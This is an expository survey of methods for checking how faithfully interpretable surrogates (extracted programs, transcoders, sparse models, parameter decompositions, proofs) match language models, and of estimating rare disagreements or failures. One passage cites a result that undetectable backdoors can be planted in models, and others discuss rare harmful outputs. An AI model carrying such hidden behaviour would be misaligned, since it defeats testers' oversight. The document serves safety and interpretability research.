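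The question-answering results need the same caution. The researchers used six multiple-choice tests on subjects such as science and everyday physical reasoning, which differ greatly from children's stories. They report that replacing 30% to 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce performance, and conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. The deletion control undermines that conclusion for GPT-2, where removing the same heads did about as well as replacing them, and undermines most of it for TinyLlama. Each test also used only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and a small loss of ability could go unnoticed.

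The best evidence for the programs is therefore the perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B, where programs beat deletion from the start. Even for these models, the study doesn't report how often the altered model gives the same next token as the original, so its results can't be converted into a coverage figure like Huang and colleagues' match accuracy.

Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully described any of the models. A substantial fraction of heads have an overlap below 60%, and the researchers attribute the loss of performance from replacing many heads mainly to these. They also suggest that the slight improvements in some models after a few replacements may resemble the effect of removing unneeded heads.

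### Transformers built to become code

Another approach is to design the model so that it converts easily into a program. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each part of the model appends a new number to the list. Each attention head learns to copy one number from one position. Each MLP consists of small units that usually take two numbers and produce one.

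The model would be hard to train if these restrictions applied from the start, because a choice between two positions can't change gradually. So the model begins with soft mixtures of many options, and training slowly forces each mixture towards a single choice. After training, the researchers check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. They use an automatic search to find a short formula for each MLP unit. Finally, they work backwards from the output and write Python for every part that contributes to it.

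In one task, the model reads a series of bits and must say whether the last two differ. The extracted code copies the previous bit, combines it with the current one using several decimal constants, and simplifies to

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the two bits. The formula gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The unsimplified code contains constants such as 3.57 and −0.61, which would tell a reader very little.

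The extracted programs were 100% accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Two of the others scored 98% and 99%, one involving division by three scored 67%, and one based on the motion of a particle in a magnetic field scored 2%. The programs also had small errors on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. The percentages measure accuracy on the task, not how closely the programs match the model.

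These scores are higher than the 90% that Huang and colleagues require, but the conditions were easier. Inputs and outputs normally had a fixed length of 10, and Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express. They say they deliberately gave up expressive power for interpretability. A task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

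A transformer designed to be converted into a program doesn't always produce a short one either. The code for adding the last two numbers was 78 lines long for a model with four layers, each with four heads and four MLP units, because several parts had learned the same operation. Penalizing the use of many variables in the output cut the code to 22 lines.

The design also influences which algorithm the model learns. The model normally used an MLP unit to calculate the larger of the last two numbers. When the researchers removed all the MLP units, an attention head learned to pick out the larger number instead. Both versions solve the task, but a program extracted from one would be a poor guide to how the other works.

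The same problem arises if someone trains a Discrete Transformer to explain an existing ordinary model. The extracted program might describe the new model perfectly, but the new model would be a surrogate for the old one, so a tester would still have to measure how often the two agree. This is less of an obstacle for someone who is free to choose the model, because they can replace the ordinary model with one that can be converted into a program, or with the program itself.

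## Sparse replacements for language models

Researchers can swap some of a language model's parts for more readable ones rather than rewriting the model as a program. The resulting *replacement model* still predicts the next token, so a tester can compare it with the original on any prompt.

A language model's original parts are hard to interpret because a single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse replacement has many more units, but only a few are active at once, or each connects to only a few others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire have each developed a sparse design, and each has a different test of whether its design matches a model well enough.

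### Readable features in place of the MLPs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs of two Anthropic models, a research model with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their surrogate for the MLPs is a *cross-layer transcoder*. It consists of *features*, units that each respond to some pattern, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and, if active, contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

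rebuilt output at layer ℓ = Σ D(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over the layers k up to and including ℓ

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the learned weights that turn these activations into output at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between the rebuilt and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token.

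The replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructed outputs in place of the MLPs' outputs. The attention heads work as usual, but the residual stream they read contains the transcoder's errors. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the 18-layer model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues measured that figure only on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it doesn't describe ordinary text. Leaving out predictable tokens makes the test harder, because even a crude surrogate would match the model on many of them, but leaving out the model's mistakes may make it easier. For example, the circuits for indirect objects agreed with GPT-2 small much less often when the model was wrong.

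### An exact match on one prompt

To study a particular prompt more closely, the researchers build a *local replacement model*. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and the error in each rebuilt MLP output:

error = real output − rebuilt output

The local model keeps the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed and adds each error back in the same place. Every layer then receives the same input as in the original run, so the final output is identical.

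This match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the features are right. If no feature were ever active, the rebuilt outputs would all be zero, the error terms would equal the real MLP outputs, and the match would still be exact. The match is also guaranteed for only one prompt, because the recorded errors and attention patterns would generally be wrong on a different one.

The local model makes influence easy to trace because, with attention and scaling fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error terms. The researchers draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*. They then measure what share of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms, which are unexplained. In one graph that they present as representative, the share was 61%, compared with 37% when each layer had its own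 transcoder.

Error terms can also make up much of a graph. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. The local model's output matched Haiku's exactly on this prompt too.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves another part of the computation out of the graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it, which is what an account of induction mainly has to explain.

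### Checking the graph by intervention

Evidence for the graphs therefore has to come from interventions on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues disabled features one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in the right order. The graphs are a fairly good guide to which features most affect which others, though a graph can rank the effects correctly and still get their sizes wrong.

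One of their case studies examines how Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has one set of pathways for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph was a good guide to which part of the answer would change, but not to its new value.

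The researchers also made the same changes in the local and original models and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders matched the original's outputs more often but seemed to reproduce the effects of interventions slightly less well. Someone who chose a transcoder by output agreement alone could therefore pick the less faithful one.

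Some choices made these tests easier to pass. The researchers kept attention fixed in the original model during interventions, and in the case studies they usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also point out that a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost certain to appear, because the intervention injects the same quantities used to calculate the graph. The indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, are the informative results.

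### Right outputs, missing steps

A transcoder can reproduce every layer's output and still misrepresent how the model computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy network. The researchers set its weights by hand, so they knew how it worked. The network receives four bits, a, b, c and d, and outputs "yes" if a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines the results.

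The transcoder rebuilt both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected combinations of the four bits and wrote the second layer's answer directly. A graph based on this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the input, without the two comparisons.

The network and its replacement respond differently to an intervention. Suppose both pairs differ, so the answer is "yes". A tester then forces the result of the first comparison to "same". The network's second layer computes its output from the forced value, so the answer changes to "no". The replacement still outputs "yes", because its first-layer features have already supplied that answer and no second-layer feature is active to change it. The replacement has 100% coverage over inputs but fails on this intervention.

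The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature's penalty grows with its activity and with the combined length of its output weights across all layers. A feature that writes to two layers, with weights of length 1 for each, has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4. Two equally active features that each write to one layer have lengths that add up to 2. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature also produces a later layer's output, even if the model doesn't compute that output the same way.

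The evidence from real language models is preliminary. The same paper reports that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. At least one account must be wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show a long chain of Copenhagen features that activate one another, while the cross-layer transcoder collapses them into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but hides a later stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features appear to reinforce each other.

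In a joint report by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how research groups reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models. They also note that attribution graphs of addition show something more like a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of digits, while other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. A transcoder may thus match a model on each prompt without revealing the general method the model uses across prompts.

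### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided some of these problems by training a readable model from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept during the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

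Each of the 20 simple test tasks required the model to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, an automatic search looked for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss down to 0.15 when mean ablation disabled everything else. The circuits were made up of single neurons and single channels within attention heads, which are much smaller units than the whole heads in the indirect-object circuit.

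Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary, *dense* models with the same training loss. In the reverse test, the researchers removed only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quoted text is due to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the type of closing mark.

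### What a loss of 0.15 allows

The loss of 0.15 is an average over prompts. A circuit would pass if it gave the right token a probability of about 86% on every prompt, but it would also pass if it were practically certain of the right token on 95% of prompts and gave it a probability of only 5% on the rest.

The target also measures success at the task instead of agreement with the full model, so a circuit can meet it without reproducing any of the model's mistakes. After each search, the researchers rescaled and shifted the circuit's final scores to lower the loss, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Meeting the target therefore shows only that a slightly adjusted circuit does the task well. Comparing the circuit's answers with the model's would give stronger evidence of fidelity.

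The ablation uses averages from general Python code, not from the task's own prompts. This makes it demanding in one way, because a circuit has to include the parts that recognise the situation as well as those that choose between the two answers. Gao and colleagues preferred this to swapping values between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swaps would not reveal the part of the circuit that tracks the name.

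They accept that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, but in their early experiments its resampling test was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is still a reasonable test because unusual values should harm a circuit much more often than they help it. This is plausible as a general rule, but in Nainani and colleagues' tests mean ablation made a circuit outperform the model, and a test based on task loss would count that as a success.

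### Predicting failures on long lists

The best evidence for one of the circuits came from inputs on which it implied that the model should fail. In this task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat, or two if it is a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues' account of the circuit has three steps:

1. Certain channels become active at each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and the average serves as a measure of depth.
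3. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

The second step is weak because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. In a simplified version, a nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has an average of 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05, below the short flat list's 0.1. The model should then close a long nested list with too few brackets.

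The full model did make this mistake when the researchers lengthened the list, and its errors tracked the strength of the depth signal. When the researchers instead raised the average by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

These tests are more informative than the pruning score, because the account predicted specific errors in the full model on new kinds of input.

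Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness is not just a side effect of sparse training. Studying only the sparse model would therefore have revealed something true about the dense ones. The shared failure is weaker evidence that the dense models count brackets in the same way, since other counting methods could also get worse with length.

The three-step account is simpler than the circuit that the search found. The researchers removed some parts by hand because they seemed redundant, and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide other computations, but they checked that it was nearly harmless here. Their published description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. They chose this circuit and two others for close study because all three looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

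### Bridges to an existing model

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to use one as a leading language model. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models to imitate an existing dense model step by step. They connected each sparse model to the dense one with *bridges*, learned translations between the models' internal values, before every attention step and every MLP.

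The training rewards agreement between the translated values. It also rewards hybrid runs, in which one model starts the computation and the other finishes it, for giving nearly the same output as the dense model. Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense steps would work, but a four-layer model has eight steps and therefore 256 possible mixtures, so the researchers trained only on runs that switch models once.

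To test a bridge, they changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. In a prompt with a double quotation mark, they moved the relevant channel towards its value for a single one. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second task, the model should follow a line ending in "return True" with a new line, and "while True" with a colon. Moving a channel towards its "while True" value made the dense model more likely to choose the colon, but the effect was smaller.

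These results show that the sparse model can help locate controls inside the dense one, though the researchers chose the channels by hand and describe the work as preliminary. The results don't establish that the dense model normally uses those controls in the same way, because a change along a learned direction can act through a normally dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues showed.

### Parts that anyone can remove in any combination

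In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of an existing language model into simpler pieces, rather than adding features or training a new model. The model, which they had trained themselves, has 67 million parameters and four layers. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. The pieces and a small remainder add up to the original weights, so using all of them reproduces the model exactly.

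An explanation of a particular prediction has to use far fewer. A second network therefore estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. If g is a piece's estimated importance, a tester may multiply that piece by any number m where

g ≤ m ≤ 1

A piece with importance 1 has to stay as it is, but removing or weakening any combination of pieces with importance 0 should leave the output nearly unchanged. On average, 205 of about 10,000 pieces in use had an importance above zero at a given token.

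Most circuit tests remove all the supposedly irrelevant parts at once, which makes them much easier to pass than Goodfire's standard. Suppose one piece raises the score of the right answer by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant. Goodfire's standard counts both as important because removing either one alone changes the score.

The standard also rules out an explanation that memorises the data. Someone could create a separate set of weights for every training text, chosen to give the model's exact output on that text, and declare all the other sets irrelevant to it. This explanation would match the model perfectly with the other sets removed, but it would fail if a tester left some of them in place, because they would interfere. The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations, since the pieces needed for one text shouldn't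 disturb the output on another.

### Random and worst-case removal

No one can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues trained the pieces on two samples of them. One sets the multipliers at random within the permitted range. The other uses an automatic search for the multipliers that do the most damage, much like the worst-case tests of hand-found circuits, except that here the search also shapes the surrogate. They then measured the loss on new text, leaving out the remainder:

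| Pieces used at each token | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row matters most to someone who wants a short explanation, because it shows the result of keeping only the pieces in that explanation. Random weakening does less damage, since it usually leaves much of each unimportant piece in place.

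The worst-case search did far more damage. The average KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. If the original were certain of a token, a divergence of 0.83 would correspond to giving that token a probability of about 44%. A surrogate that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, then, the search had found removals that made the model confidently wrong, although they affected only pieces rated less than fully important.

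Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal. Thousands of unused pieces each have tiny effects that normally cancel out, but someone who searches hard enough can find combinations whose effects add up. The researchers suggest asking which combinations a person would realistically remove when studying or editing the model. That is reasonable if the person can list those uses in advance. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to merge many small explanations into one account of the whole model, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their pieces are robust enough for that.

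### Loss expressed as training compute

The right-hand column of the table converts each loss into an amount of training. A model's loss falls as training proceeds, so a researcher can look up the point at which the original model had the same loss as the surrogate:

compute recovered = compute used when the original first reached the surrogate's loss / total compute used in training

Gao and other OpenAI researchers used this measure in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). According to Bushnaq and colleagues, Gao's team replaced the values at one layer of GPT-4 with values rebuilt from a few of 16 million learned directions. The altered model performed only as well as GPT-4 would have with 10% of its training compute.

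Converting loss to compute is useful because small increases in loss can be hard to judge. Randomly weakening the unimportant pieces raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Measured against a baseline that gives every token equal probability, this recovers about 98% of the loss, which sounds nearly perfect. But the compute figure is 27%, because most of the early improvement in training takes little compute and the last few hundredths take much more. Greenblatt similarly suggested that explanations of large models might need to recover about 99% of performance.

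The measure still depends on how the original was trained. If a developer keeps training long after progress has slowed, even a tiny increase in loss corresponds to a large share of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore warn that comparisons between models assume similarly efficient training. A surrogate at 27% also needn't behave as the original did at that stage of training.

### How a small average hides a large error

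Because compute recovered is based on the average loss, it can also hide large errors on a few tokens. Suppose a surrogate matches the model exactly on 99 tokens out of 100, but cuts the probability of the right token from 90% to 0.6% on the other one. The loss on that token rises by about 5, but the average rises by only 0.05. If this happened on one token in 500, the average would rise by 0.01, the same as the increase in the table when all the pieces are in use.

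The one token that a sparse replacement gets wrong in a computer program might be a closing bracket, without which the program wouldn't run. Average KL divergence dilutes a rare failure like this among many easy tokens, even though it doesn't let gains on some tokens cancel losses on others.

Ameisen and colleagues' choice of prompts reduces the dilution by removing tokens on which agreement is easy. A tester could also report the share of tokens on which the loss rises by more than a stated amount. Either method would give more information about local failures than converting the same average into compute.

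### Clean inputs and inherited errors

When a surrogate replaces several layers, the tester has to decide what the later layers receive. In a *clean-input* test, each replacement receives the values the original model would have had at that point. In an *error-propagating* test, it receives what the earlier replacements produced, including their mistakes. If each replacement behaved like the original layer, the two tests would give similar results.

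Bushnaq and colleagues compared their pieces with per-layer transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output. They replaced all four MLPs and measured the increase in loss:

| Surrogate | Clean-input test | Error-propagating test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with inherited errors | About 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
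| Goodfire's pieces | About 0.32 to 0.42 | About 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Those trained with inherited errors had apparently learned to correct one another's mistakes, which helps the final output but isn't what the original layers do. Cross-layer transcoders trained the same ways showed the same pattern. The best transcoders beat Goodfire's pieces in the matching test, so anyone who ran only that test would have preferred the transcoders.

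These figures don't apply directly to Anthropic's transcoders, which are trained for a different goal, to rebuild each layer's output from clean inputs. But their 50% agreement comes from a test in which errors propagate, and Ameisen and colleagues note that the transcoder there receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Goodfire's pieces were stable across tests, but they may not be the only correct ones. When the researchers repeated the method with different random seeds, the best-matching pieces had an average similarity of only 0.28, where identical pieces score 1. The directions that the pieces read and write, compared separately, scored about 0.5, while the output directions of per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

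The researchers also tried editing the model through a piece that was active mainly at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They altered its output to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, with limited effects on other text. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, while fine-tuning on 10 examples did better near emoticons but worse on text in general. The researchers say they chose this case because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

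## Disagreements too rare to find by sampling

If a tester runs a model and its surrogate on random queries and sees no disagreement, disagreements are probably rare, but they may still exist. Rare disagreements matter most for models that many people use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that rare worst-case behaviour will occur when people query models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million event happens about a thousand times.

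### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that model and surrogate disagree on a random query with probability p. The probability that n independent queries all show agreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the solution is p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, because if the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time.

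After 3,000 random tests with no disagreement, the surrogate could still be wrong in one case in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million such tests. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, because the upper bound after n tests goes from 3/n to 4.6/n, whereas ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. In the invented loan model, where one applicant in 10,000 has the code 7Q, a tester needs about 30,000 random applicants for a 95% chance of seeing the exception at least once.

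The 3/n rule treats each query as a pass or a failure. In the study that tested circuits on a million pairs of inputs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also derived a bound on the size of disagreements. The tester measures the KL divergence on n independent queries and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The value in position k is at least as large as the true p-th percentile with probability

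Pr( X ≤ k − 1 ), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p

Here X is the number of measured values that fall below the true percentile. For 95% confidence about the 99th percentile, one row of their table gives 1,049 samples, and the tester reads off the sixth-largest value, which is 99.5% of the way up the sorted list. The tester can then be fairly confident that at most 1% of queries have a larger divergence than this value, but the bound doesn't limit how large the divergence can be on those queries.

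Both bounds require independent queries. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's study, each input appears in 1,000 of the million pairs, so they suggest treating the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples. This is cautious but gives about 93% confidence in the same bound on the 99th percentile.

### Why the bounds fail when inputs change

A bound from random testing applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose a tester checks 30,000 loan applicants and finds none with code 7Q. The resulting bound of one error in 10,000 is correct. If applicants then learn about the code and one in ten starts using it, the income rule will be wrong for 10% of applicants, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed.

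If the mix of queries changes but no kind of query becomes more than R times as common as before, the rate of disagreement can rise at most R-fold, so the new bound is 3R/n. But R was 1,000 in the loan example, and no finite R is large enough if people start sending queries that never occurred before. The indirect-object circuit would also do worse if users began writing mostly about kisses and necklaces.

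The 3/n rule also fails if the tester used the same queries to choose the surrogate. A search through thousands of candidate circuits may find one that fits those queries partly by luck, so the tester needs fresh queries to estimate that circuit's error rate.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

One way to study events that random sampling would miss is to estimate their probability from the model's weights and internal values. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for doing this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on random inputs from each of eight precisely defined distributions. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, and gave the estimation methods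 far less computation. They studied tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

*Importance sampling* deliberately draws inputs that are likely to produce the rare event, then corrects for having done so:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ hit(x) · P(x) / R(x), summed over the n sampled inputs x

Hit(x) is 1 if the event happens on input x and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the input's real probability, and R(x) is its probability under the tester's altered sampling. For the loan model, a tester could put the code 7Q on half of the sampled files. Each 7Q file would then have a weight of P(x)/R(x) = 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 1,000 files, about 500 would show a disagreement, so the estimate would be 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 10,000. This is the correct rate, and an ordinary sample of 1,000 files would usually contain no 7Q file from which to estimate it.

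The tester in this example already knew which code to look for. Wu and Hilton's methods instead search for inputs that push the model towards the chosen token. If the search misses them all, the estimate is zero, the same as for an event that can't happen.

The alternative is *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the probability from the model's internal values without finding an input that triggers the event. One version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final internal values on ordinary inputs. It splits each record into the part that bears most directly on the chosen token and the rest, then combines every first part with every second part. With 1,000 inputs, this gives a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even though none of the real inputs did. But the method assumes the two parts vary independently, and its estimate can be wrong if they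 don't.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation and that both beat ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise this comparison because it adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which someone using the method in practice wouldn't know. Wu and Hilton made the adjustment because their measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero. When Parulekar and Liu ran their own tests without it, importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

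Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare output token in stages. It generates artificial internal values, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, generates similar ones, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each threshold. If a tenth pass each time, nine thresholds give a probability of one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those of quadratic logit decomposition, but varied more in accuracy from token to token. Some were far too low, mainly because the artificial values did not match the extremes of the real ones.

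A tester could in principle use these methods to estimate how often a surrogate fails, by running it and the model on the same inputs and treating disagreement as the rare event. But the studies above only estimate how often one model produces one token, on inputs drawn from distributions that someone can write down exactly. Importance sampling needs the exact probability of each input, which nobody has for the questions people send to a chatbot.

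*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates how often a model's randomly varying answers to a given question are harmful. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference between the two versions. According to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method can reveal rare answers only to questions that someone has thought to test.

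### Using structure instead of samples

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since set itself the goal of beating random sampling by analysing how a network works. Its 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. A tester can estimate the three separate probabilities with roughly 3 million samples, whereas observing all three conditions together would take about 10¹⁸.

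The gain depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. An explanation used this way therefore has to be right about how often rare events occur together, which ordinary tests of agreement hardly check.

The center conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no larger than the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. It calls this the *matching sampling principle*. An algorithm would read the explanation, so it could be as incomprehensible to people as the network is. A surrogate usually helps people both predict a model's behaviour and understand it, but the center's explanations could help only with prediction.

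In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved part of this goal for simple networks with random weights. Their method starts from the averages, correlations and other statistics of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any individual input through the network.

The test networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and the rare event was a value in the last hidden layer exceeding 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the method had a typical error under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. It beat the alternatives until the events were nearly 100 times rarer than that. With the same computation, ordinary sampling does worse than always guessing zero once an event is rarer than about one in 5,695.

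These results don't yet extend to the models people want explained. The method's guarantees cover random weights, and the researchers describe trained networks as a key challenge because training creates structure that the calculation doesn't account for. Greater depth also caused problems, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version of the calculation did worse than sampling.

### Proving a bound from an explanation

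An estimate based on sampling can be wrong with no sign of a problem, and more queries don't always help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in a model that no efficient set of queries will find. A proof based on the model's weights can cover inputs that nobody has tested.

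In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. They trained 151 of these models, each with one layer and one attention head, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

Their explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The natural surrogate is the instruction "return the largest number", which is always correct, so the surrogate's coverage on evenly drawn inputs equals the model's accuracy on them. A proof that the model is at least 95% accurate therefore proves the same bound for coverage.

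The simplest proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Suppose the input is 4, 7, 9, 2. The researchers proved that the model must answer correctly if it does so on certain simpler lists, each containing only the largest number (9), the last number (2) and at most one other number from the input. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use the explanation to group many of these lists together and assume the worst case for the differences within each group.

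| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group lists and assume the worst within each group | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs are less tight because they replace whatever the explanation leaves out with the worst possible values. This resembles the worst-case removals that Bushnaq and colleagues searched for, except that a proof has to cover every possible value, including those a search might miss.

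A bound can be loose even when the explanation is good. The last two rows of the table use much the same understanding of the model, but the cruder method takes the worst case of two quantities separately even when both depend on the same number, so it can assume two different values for that number at once. The quality of the explanation also matters. For some types of proof, the bound was tighter for models that fit the explanation better, with attention that depended more purely on the size of the numbers.

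Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the values needed to describe the model's behaviour given the proof's assumptions. The proof that runs the model on every input leaves about a billion values, one for each possible answer to each input. The proof that checks lists with at most three different numbers leaves about 16,000. This count is a rough measure of simplicity that can be considered alongside the guaranteed coverage.

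Sampling would be easier to set up as a measure of these models' accuracy, and its bound would usually be tighter. A random sample of 3,000 inputs would typically contain two or three errors, which limits the error rate to about a quarter of 1% with 95% confidence. The 95.3% proof allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, but it is certain and identifies particular inputs on which the model must be right. Those inputs form a declared domain on which the surrogate can't fail, however common each input becomes. The proof doesn't rule out rare disagreements on the remaining inputs.

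The main obstacle to larger proofs is that small errors add up. The calculation that decides where the head attends multiplies several tables of numbers. The researchers could replace the final result with a simple pattern and lose little. But when they simplified each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless, although the actual error remained small. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer, and suggest that future work might have to settle for typical-case estimates instead of worst-case guarantees.

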